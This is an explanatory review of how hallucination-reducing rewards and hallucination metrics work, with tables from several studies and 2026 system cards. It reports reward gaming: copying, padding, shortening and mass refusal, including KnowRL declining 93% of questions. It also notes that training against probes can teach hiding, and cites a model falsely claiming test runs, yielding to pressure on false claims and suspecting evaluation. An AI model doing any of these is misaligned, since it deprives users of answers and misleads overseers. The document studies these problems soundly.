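The released KnowRL model also refuses often. It refused 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10.2% before KnowRL training. Its correct answers fell from nine to two and its wrong answers from 440 to 33, yet its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because accuracy is calculated only on the questions the model answers. The drop in wrong answers benefits users, but the higher accuracy does not mean that the model gained knowledge.

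Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method for the common test. They call the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* "FactGRPO". The F1 column counts only claims relevant to the question.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Factual precision | F1@20, relevant claims | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
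| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

No method gave a substantial gain. FactGRPO's improvement in F1 is statistically significant at *K* = 20 but not at *K* = 23. FAITH has the highest precision only because it answers very little.

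Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favour length, format or brevity over factuality. Their results support this more strongly for the reward formulas than for what the policies learned from them. With both FAITH and FactGRPO, the damage came during the imitation stage, before the policy had received any reward. FAITH's biographies shrank from 274 words to three during this stage, whose examples were short answers to factual questions, and stayed at three words after reinforcement learning. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA had fallen to 23.6% after imitation.

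The evidence on padding is similar. In one biography from an early FactGRPO run, the model wrote that it had no information on the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do and named three famous ones. The factuality term was 0.93 and the relevance term was 0. A policy could clearly exploit such a reward. But with FactGRPO training, the number of supported but irrelevant claims fell from 1.4 to about 1.1 per biography, and rose only from 4.0 to 4.4 per answer on more general questions. There is therefore little sign that the policy learned to pad in this training run.

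The strongest evidence against the rewards comes from scoring every model's answers with each method's reward. FLAME's reward ranked the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own. FactGRPO's reward ranked FactGRPO's answers highest, but only because all the others failed its format check. A reward that does not give higher scores to the model trained on it, or does so only because of formatting, is a poor measure of factuality.

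The common test shows that the published gains are fragile, but it has important limits and doesn't show that these rewards can't work. It used one model with eight billion parameters and trained small adapters instead of all the weights. Each method had a single training run, usually shorter than the original. FactGRPO was trained for 400 steps, about 11% of the published number. Its developers had reported that precision on biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, and Luo and colleagues' gain on Llama-3.1-8B suggests that fuller training can raise the score.

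### Padding and caution in a medical model

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result from a much larger model, which has 235 billion parameters and gives medical advice. Its developers identify two ways to game a penalty on the share of bad claims. A policy can add true but unimportant statements, which lower the share, or it can write short, cautious answers with little to get wrong.

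Their reward has two parts:

reward = R_task + g(R_task) · R_fact

R_task measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the answer meets a list of clinical criteria. R_fact is the negative of the weighted share of claims that a search-based checker marks as refuted or uncertain. The factor *g* rises from almost 0 at a task score of 0.75 to almost 1 at 0.95, so the factual penalty applies only once an answer is good enough to be useful. A policy that cuts useful content to avoid errors loses task reward.

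The training reduced refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the score on the medical benchmark HealthBench fell from 66.2 to 65.1. This is good evidence that a factual penalty can work without making a model evasive. However, the evaluation used a stricter version of the same checking system, so the results would not show an error that both versions make.

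The protection against padding is weaker than the paper suggests. The system merges claims that mean the same thing, which stops a policy from padding an answer by rewording one true claim. It also weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, to give central statements more weight. But an irrelevant fact with its own sentence matches that sentence almost perfectly, so it gets nearly full weight. A policy could therefore still dilute an error by adding several different irrelevant facts.

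The factor *g* could also favour a worse answer if errors were common. If 30% of the weighted claims were bad, an answer with a task score of 0.75 would earn about 0.75, while one with a task score of 0.95 would earn only about 0.65. At this model's actual error rates, the better answer earns more.

### Copying instead of writing

When answers must be grounded in a source, a policy can gain reward even more simply by copying. A policy summarizing the tourist leaflet can copy sentences from it, and the checker will nearly always accept them. Pham and colleagues found that sentences models write themselves are unsupported several times as often as copied ones. In human labels on RAGTruth, 12.2% of self-written sentences are unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones.

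If the reward is the share of supported sentences, it equals

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

where s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the documents support, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied. With the RAGTruth rates, raising ρ from 40% to 70% increases the reward by about three points, even if the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. In the table, "copied" is the share of words in verbatim runs of at least five words. An "empty" sentence is one the checker would accept from the question alone.

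| Training | Reward | Copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

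Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers shrank to 14 words, consisted mostly of copied text and matched the reference answers far less often. The KL penalty kept copying from increasing, but refusals more than doubled and the answers became shorter and less informative. A direct penalty on copying made the policy refuse almost two thirds of the questions. Each penalty blocked one way of raising the reward but left others, because the checker still gave credit for any sentence it had no grounds to reject.

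GRPO adds to the problem by giving every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO changed, it made 75.5% of the grounded ones more likely, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns nothing if at least half of it is copied or if the question alone supports it. Otherwise, its credit depends on the checker's probability *p* that the documents support it:

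credit = max(0, 1 − ln p / ln 0.5)

The credit is 0 at a probability of 0.5 or below, 0.26 at 0.6 and 0.96 at 0.97. ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of sampled answers.

Suppose one answer copies a sentence from the leaflet and adds "The Forth Bridge is a bridge." Another contains "Trains have crossed the Forth here since 1890", with a *p* of 0.97, and "Its frame is wrought iron", with a *p* of 0.03. The ordinary reward gives the answers 1 and 0.5, so GRPO makes both sentences of the useless answer more likely and the good sentence about trains less likely. Under ASC, the sentence about trains has an advantage of +1.73, and the other three sentences each have an advantage of −0.58.

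Pham and colleagues tested ASC on four models and five sets of questions. It reduced unsupported self-written sentences by a median of 38%, according to a judge that had no part in training. The models also wrote more supported sentences of their own in all 20 combinations, with a median increase of 46%. Copying, refusals and empty sentences did not increase in any combination. The other training methods nearly always made at least one of these worse or shortened the answers.

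People checked Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 questions and found 33.2% of sentences unsupported before ASC and 24.8% after. That is a reduction of about a quarter, whereas the automatic judge measured a 38% reduction for the same model and question set. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than the headline figure, but the human measurement doesn't depend on the checker that supplied the reward.

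ASC's copying test checks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. ASC also gives no credit for declining to answer, so the models declined less often, even when the documents did not contain the answer. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters, and each rival training method was run only once.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

A reward can also be based on a list of what a useful answer needs to cover. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two language models list required and optional points for each training question, and a third merge the lists into a rubric. An answer scores up to 0.8 for the required points, in proportion to how many it includes. It can score up to another 0.2 for optional points, but only if it includes all the required ones.

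They combined this coverage score *C* with a grounding score *G*, which is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and with a preference score *w* from a judge:

reward = 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1w

Suppose the rubric for the Forth Bridge requires its location, opening date and material, and treats the engineers and UNESCO listing as optional. If we leave out *w*, a complete and correct answer earns 0.90. A single true sentence about the opening date earns 0.61, and a complete answer that wrongly gives the material as "wrought iron" earns 0.40 if the judge counts the material as covered. A reward based on grounding alone gives these three answers 1, 1 and 0. The rubric rewards the policy for writing more than one safe sentence, but the error still lowers the reward more than the missing points do.

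The table shows how Qwen3-4B changed under different rewards. The first three measures come from FACTS Grounding, a set of questions with documents, and average the verdicts of two graders. The last column shows how often another grader, GPT-4.1, preferred the model's creative writing to that of a fixed baseline.

| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Rubric coverage | Claims per answer | Creative writing wins |
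|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (before training) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 10.8% |
| Grounding, supported-sentence count and preference | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 20.6% |
| Rubric only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 37.6% |
| Grounding, rubric and preference | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 29.2% |

Training on grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers but halved the number of claims. It also made the model worse at creative writing, which has little to do with checking facts. With the rubric alone, the model covered far more, but fewer of its answers were fully grounded. The combined reward improved on the untrained model on every measure in the table, but it lost much of the gain in grounding.

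The creative-writing result is more independent evidence than the grounding and coverage scores, which use much the same grading instructions as the reward. A second small model showed a similar tradeoff, but the paper's tables give different values for some of its scores. The training did not help with closed-book biographies, where almost every answer contained at least one unsupported sentence under most of the rewards. A rubric that lists the facts an answer should contain does not give the model knowledge it lacks.

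### Probes as the reward

The strongest case for using a detector as a reward comes from Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire. Their system uses four probes, trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. As Gemma-3-12B writes a long answer, one probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and another flags claims that are probably hallucinated. A separate prompt then asks the policy to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. The third probe scores retractions, and the fourth scores corrections.

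The reward multiplies the probe's score by scores for legibility and staying on topic. A policy could learn to retract everything, because a retraction only has to admit a specific mistake, while a correction must also give the right fact. Training therefore steers the policy towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

The probes that supply the reward read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The policy therefore cannot raise its score by altering its own activations. It has to write different text, which could still exploit a probe's mistakes. Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor detects. Prasad and colleagues report that their policy learned the intended behaviour instead, but they caution that longer training might change this. In one run, the reward probes also selected good interventions about equally well whether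 they read the frozen model or the trained policy.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, with the best of 32 attempts chosen for each intervention. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the policy hallucinating less when it wrote without help. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The last 13 came from the interventions directly resolving hallucinations. Most of the benefit therefore requires running the detector while the model is in use. The untrained model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and interventions.

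The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation. In use, at a fixed threshold of 0.7, the monitoring system had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so it missed 44% of the hallucinations. AUROC is not directly comparable with precision or recall, so these figures do not show how much accuracy the probe lost. But the probe's task was harder in use, because it had to read the trained policy's activations and rely on another probe to find the claims. The policy corrected 22% of the hallucinations the system caught, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest, so the interventions resolved about a third of all hallucinations.

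The trained model shows little sign of having gamed the reward by saying less. Its answers contained an average of 63.4 claims without inserted interventions and 59.1 with them, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. Probes could make checking every claim during training affordable.

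The main weakness is that Gemini graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini consistently misses some kind of falsehood, the probes will learn to miss it too, the policy may learn to write it, and the evaluation will not count it. The team checked a sample of the labels by hand, which lowers this risk. Even so, the 58% is best read as a reduction in what Gemini marks as hallucinated.

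### Safeguards with evidence behind them

Changing what earns credit has worked better than adding penalties for individual kinds of gaming. Sentence-level credit has the strongest evidence, because people and checkers outside the training process confirmed the improvement. Rubrics also have support from an outside grader, but only on small models. Applying a factual penalty only to useful answers worked at a much larger scale, though the developers measured the result with their own checking system. A frozen reward model looks promising, but it was tested on only one policy for 360 training steps. The KL penalty helps slow drift, but Pham and colleagues' experiments show that it is not enough by itself.

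Developers can also keep the detector out of the reward and use it only to prepare training examples. In Luo and colleagues' own method, VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning, and a threshold turns the scores into labels such as "reliable" and "unreliable". GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer so that its facts come only from the reliable steps. The model learns to imitate the labels and the rewritten answer. Its own attempts are never scored, so it has no reward to game, but it can still learn VeriScore's mistakes.

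This method raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K to 71.8, compared with 68.0 for the claim-count reward and 68.1 for the binary one. On Qwen3-8B, where neither reward had helped much, it raised factual precision from 60.2% to 70.8%. But the Qwen models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, so part of the gain in precision came from leaving out doubtful material, some of which will be true.

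## Does a falling hallucination rate mean the model improved?

Developers can track a model's hallucination rate by running the same detector after each round of training. If the rate falls, the model may be making fewer false statements. It may also be writing less, declining more questions or making errors that the detector misses. Telling these explanations apart requires more than the rate, but a few extra counts and some human labelling are usually enough.

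### Tracking a model across training rounds

To track the hallucination rate, developers start with a fixed set of prompts that resemble what users ask. They keep these prompts out of the training data, because a model that has learned the answers will score better without becoming more reliable on other questions. After each round of training, a script sends the prompts to the new version with the same instructions, sampling temperature, length limit and access to search. The instructions matter because a model will decline to answer more often if told to answer only when confident.

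The detector has to stay the same too. If the grader is another company's model, the developer should use a dated version, since an update could change the verdicts. Web pages also change, so a search-based checker should store the pages it finds. As a control, the developer can grade the first version's saved answers again in every round. Those answers never change, so any change in their measured hallucination rate must come from the grader or the evidence. If the developer replaces the grader, running both graders on the same saved answers shows how much of a change comes from the replacement.

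The comparison models can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives figures for the latest versions of live models such as o3, so they may differ slightly from the figures OpenAI published at launch.

For each version, the script should record how many prompts the model declined, how many claims it made and how many of them were wrong. In this imaginary example, an old version and four possible successors each receive 100 prompts:

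| Version | Prompts declined | Claims | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Share wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old | 5 | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| More accurate | 5 | 1,000 | 30 | 970 | 3% |
| Shorter answers | 5 | 400 | 12 | 388 | 3% |
| More refusals | 50 | 500 | 15 | 485 | 3% |
| Padded answers | 5 | 1,700 | 51 | 1,649 | 3% |

All four successors have the same hallucination rate, but only the first makes fewer errors without giving users less information. The version with padded answers makes one more error than the old version. A policy can learn to give short or padded answers by exploiting flaws in its reward, so developers need these counts most when a detector supplied that reward.

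Finally, people check a random sample of claims from every version of the model, because the detector's accuracy can change as the model's writing changes.

### Three rates with one name

In August 2025, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.5% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. Three months later, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. The figures are compatible because they measure different quantities on different questions.

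OpenAI's figure is the share of claims that are wrong:

claim error rate = wrong claims / all claims

OpenAI also reports the share of answers that contain at least one major error:

answer error rate = answers with a major error / all answers

The relationship between these two rates depends on how the errors are spread across answers. If 100 answers contain ten claims each and 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the claim error rate is 5%. If all 50 errors are major, the answer error rate is 50% when each error is in a different answer, but only 5% when the errors make up every claim in five answers. The answer error rate matters more to someone who will reject a whole answer over one serious mistake. It also tends to rise with answer length, since a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong.

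Artificial Analysis' figure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous or easy ones. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grader marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, on a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

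If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers,

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The denominator leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, so its rate of 81% means it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly.

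This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers plus declined questions, so it can rise when a model improves. For example, a model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 incorrectly and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 30/40, or 75%, although the model makes no new mistakes. A model can also lower the rate by declining questions it would have answered correctly.

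Jackson and colleagues therefore combine right and wrong answers in an index:

index = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

In the same example, the index rises from 10 to 30, reflecting the improvement. But a model that declines every question scores 0, and in November 2025 that score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct. The index also counts a lucky guess as knowledge, so it would miss some of the confident guesses that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 5.

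OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" in yet another way for SimpleQA, where its figures are consistent with the share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly. The last column below applies Artificial Analysis' definition to OpenAI's figures, assuming that the model abstained on every remaining question.

| Model, without search | Correct | Incorrect | Remainder | Incorrect among those not correct |
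|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

Per 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers than o4-mini and two fewer right ones, mostly because it abstained more often. This is an improvement if the developer wants fewer wrong answers, but not if the goal is a model that answers more questions correctly.

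### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

With recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and a true hallucination rate of *h*, a detector's measured rate is r·h + f(1 − h). Solving for *h* gives the correction formula used earlier:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction works only if *r* and *f* are accurate for the version being tested. The table starts with the earlier example of a detector with 80% recall and 10% false alarms. The last column applies those rates to every version, as a developer would after measuring the detector only once.

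| Version | True rate | Recall | False alarm rate | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Old | 5% | 80% | 10% | 13.5% | 5.0% |
| New, half as many false claims | 2.5% | 80% | 10% | 11.75% | 2.5% |
| New, errors harder to detect | 5% | 50% | 10% | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| New, correct claims easier to confirm | 5% | 80% | 8% | 11.6% | 2.3% |

All three new versions have a much lower measured hallucination rate than the old one, but only the first makes fewer false claims. The third has the lowest measured rate because the measurement is so sensitive to false alarms.

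Feedback training could plausibly lower the measured hallucination rate without making the model more accurate. A model might stop writing that the frame of the Forth Bridge, which is steel, is wrought iron, and start writing that the bridge "reflects the Victorian mastery of wrought iron". The second claim is just as misleading, but a checker is less likely to find a page that clearly contradicts it. A model might also learn to phrase true statements in the words of well-known web pages, so that the checker wrongly flags fewer of them.

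Random variation can also change the measured rate. With 1,000 independent claims, a measured rate of 13.5% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The correction in this example divides by 0.7, which increases the standard error to about 1.5 points on a true rate of only 5%. A developer would need about 2,900 independent claims from each version for a drop from 13.5% to 11.75% to be twice its standard error. In practice the developer needs more, because errors in the same answer often occur together.

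If people label random samples of flagged and unflagged claims from every version, the developer no longer has to assume that the detector's accuracy stays constant:

true rate = flagged share × share of flags that are right + unflagged share × share of unflagged claims that are false

For the old version, this gives 13.5% × 40/135 + 86.5% × 10/865, or 5%. With 200 labels in each sample, the standard error is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for 400 claims chosen without the detector's help. That is accurate enough to detect a halving of the true rate in most cases. The method also works if the detector's recall has fallen, because people check claims that the detector passed. However, people miss errors too, and a new version might make errors that are harder for both the detector and the labellers to find.

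### A fall produced by relabelling

*Automating RLHF-Based Hallucination Tracking* (Al-Yaychli, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) set out to follow GPT-3.5-Turbo and three small models (Phi-1, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B) through ten rounds of RLHF. Each model's measured hallucination rate fell from 50% to less than 1%, but for some models a second measure, the intrinsic rate, remained high or rose. The team concluded that RLHF can hide a model's underlying tendency to hallucinate.

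The measured hallucination rate falls because of how the simulation changes its labels. It starts with 1,000 AI-written texts, half of them labelled as hallucinations. In each round, a model continues each text by five tokens. A program then simulates biased human feedback by giving each text still labelled as a hallucination a 40% chance of being relabelled as correct. Texts labelled as correct keep their label. The measured rate is the share of texts still labelled as hallucinations, and the next round starts from the new labels. The team describes no step that trains the models, and the relabelling rule does not depend on what they write.

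After *t* rounds, the expected result is therefore

measured rate = 50% × 0.6^t

This gives 30% after one round, and Al-Yaychli and colleagues report 30.2%, 29.6% and 28.4% for three of the models. After ten rounds it gives 0.3%, or three texts in 1,000. The reported final rates are 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.3%, or one to four texts. Chance can explain differences this small, so the results show no sign that any model improved.

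The correction formula leads to the same conclusion. Judged against the original labels, the updated labels have no false alarms, but their recall falls to 60% after one round and about 0.6% after ten. Dividing the final measured rate of 0.3% by that final recall gives 50%, the starting rate.

The intrinsic rate is not a measurement either. Its basic formula is

intrinsic rate = min(1, 50% × 1.25^t)

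The growth of 25% per round is an assumption, and an optional adjustment slows it. Without that adjustment, the rate reaches 100% in the fourth round regardless of the model's output. For Phi-1, the team instead used a formula whose output declines, then described the result as "true correction". Sheared-LLaMA and GPT-3.5-Turbo both finish with an intrinsic rate of exactly 45.2%, which a shared formula explains more easily than coincidence.

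The team also averages the measured and intrinsic rates into a composite risk score and projects that DeepSeek-Coder's score will reach 100% after about 13 rounds. But if the measured rate stays near zero, the score cannot rise above about 50%, because the intrinsic rate cannot exceed 100%.

Al-Yaychli and colleagues' warning is still reasonable. If raters approve false answers, a hallucination rate based on their judgments will fall even though the errors remain, and training on those judgments may encourage more errors. The simulation cannot establish that this happens, because it assumes both the mislabelling and the growth in hidden errors. To test it, researchers could train models on feedback with a known share of mistakes, then compare the hallucination rates given by that feedback and by independent labels. Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which people accepted more wrong answers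 after RLHF, are much better evidence for the danger.

### GPT-5 in ordinary conversations

OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5 avoids several of these problems. The company used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. A grader with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and identified major and minor errors. GPT-5 has a fast version, gpt-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, and a reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, which replaced o3. The first three columns contain OpenAI's figures, and the last is calculated from them.

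| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

OpenAI published the number of correct claims, so readers can check whether the new models made fewer wrong claims only because they wrote less. The reasoning version made about 70% fewer wrong claims per answer than o3 but only 6% fewer correct ones, so shorter answers explain little of its improvement. The fast version's gain is less clear because it made 38% fewer wrong claims but also 13% fewer correct ones.

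If 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one error. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few answers.

To validate the grader, people judged the claims it had extracted and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time, close to the 78% agreement between the two annotators in Amatya and colleagues' audit. OpenAI then examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

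The 75% agreement figure does not give the grader's recall or its false alarm rate. It also seems to come from an unusual sample of claims. The grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as wrong. In a random sample with 25% disagreement, at least nearly half of the disagreements would then be claims that people rejected and the grader accepted. That is hard to reconcile with the grader usually finding more errors than people do, so the sample probably contained extra claims that the grader had flagged.

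Even without those error rates, the correction formula supports a real improvement. If a detector flags false claims more often than correct ones, its false alarm rate cannot exceed the hallucination rate it measures. The grader's false alarm rate on gpt-5-thinking was therefore at most 4.5%. If the grader was equally accurate on both reasoning models, false alarms make the improvement look smaller than it was. The true hallucination rate fell by 65% if there were no false alarms, and by 77% if the false alarm rate was 2%.

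A drop in the grader's recall could still exaggerate the improvement, but only a very large drop could explain all of it. If the grader made no false alarms and had a recall of 80% on o3, its recall would have to fall to 28% on gpt-5-thinking. A change in style alone is unlikely to cause a drop that large. It would be more plausible if OpenAI had trained the model against the same grader. The company describes using an automatic sycophancy score as a reward, but it doesn't mention using the grader this way in its account of the hallucination tests.

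OpenAI ran a second test with prompts from LongFact and FActScore. o3 graded the answers by listing the claims relevant to each prompt, checking them in batches of ten with web search, and marking each one true, false or unsure. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models being tested could search the web. Since o3 also graded its own answers, it may have missed some of its own mistakes, which would make the comparison understate gpt-5-thinking's advantage.

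On SimpleQA, by contrast, these two models had almost the same accuracy without search, and wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%. One explanation is that a long answer can include some facts and omit others, while each SimpleQA question is about one particular fact. A model can make fewer errors in long answers by leaving out details it has low confidence in, even if its factual knowledge has not improved.

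### What the 2026 releases measure

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, includes a narrower test of factual hallucinations. The test used only the public questions from AA-Omniscience, which have short answers, and the model answered them without search. Anthropic ran it on Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity.

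The new model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, was 0.57. That was higher than every other Claude model's score except Mythos 5's, which was slightly higher but within the margin of error. Whether the new model is an improvement on Mythos 5 therefore depends on how easily the user can spot or recover from an error.

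The test does not measure errors in long answers, answers based on supplied documents or answers written with search, which are common ways to use these models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that an earlier Anthropic card, for Claude Mythos Preview, also included SimpleQA Verified and a set of questions in 12 languages.

The Fable 5.1 card also reports false statements that do not come from a lack of knowledge. In one test, a prompt or a user pressures the model to contradict a belief it has already stated. The new model gave in more often than other recent Claude models. For instance, it wrote that the moon landing was fake when a system prompt steered it that way. In its reasoning text, it often described the claim as false but harmless. A closed-book score from AA-Omniscience would not show this change, because that test does not pressure the model to give a wrong answer.

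Models also make false statements about their own work. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a game during a coding session where it could not run code, then reported that the second strategy won decisively "in my runs". A detector could check that claim against the session's log, but not through a web search. Anthropic's automated audit found that the final model less often invented inputs or falsely claimed to have finished tasks than previous models.

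OpenAI measures related behaviour under different names. When it removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave deceptive answers in 87% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 9%, results that the GPT-5 card lists under deception instead of hallucination. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, reports a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post does not define the benchmark, but elsewhere it describes a threefold drop in inaccurate statements about what the model can do, which matches those numbers. The 4.2% therefore probably measures false claims such as being able to send an email when no email tool is available. It is not comparable with GPT-5's 4.5% for factual claims.

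For comparisons between companies, the most useful results come from the October 2026 revision of Artificial Analysis' test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on the index, with 54 points. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and 46 points on the index. These figures imply the following approximate results for 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
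|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |

Carbon's correct, incorrect and remaining answers add up to 101 because of rounding. Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does the user less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for someone collecting ideas to check later, but not for someone looking up a drug dose.

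An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, showed a similar pattern. It ranked first on both the index and accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucinations, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI.

Reporters can easily confuse the index with the hallucination rate. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its index score. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of only 4%. Argon is not among the top three on the index, which means it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

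Even a ranking that includes both measures can lower a model's score for giving a correct answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. For a model with Fable 5.1's approximate results, replacing one abstention in 100 questions with a correct answer would raise accuracy by one point, but it would also raise the hallucination rate by 2.2 points because the rate's denominator would shrink. The overall index would gain 0.10 points from the first change and lose 0.11 from the second, a net loss of 0.01.

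Changes to the test can also look like changes in the models. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Anthropic's net score for its new model was equivalent to 57 points, compared with 46 on the revised test. The removal of easy questions probably explains much of that gap, although the settings also differed. Despite the harder questions, the best score rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 a year later. This is strong evidence that the best models have become more reliable on closed-book questions. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the average difference between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points.

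A fixed test may still give a poor estimate of ordinary behaviour if models can recognize it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Nobody has shown that this suspicion changes how often a model hallucinates, but a model could plausibly answer more carefully when a question looks like a test. Developers can check by running the same detector on a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did with prompts modelled on ChatGPT use, and seeing whether the rate falls there too.
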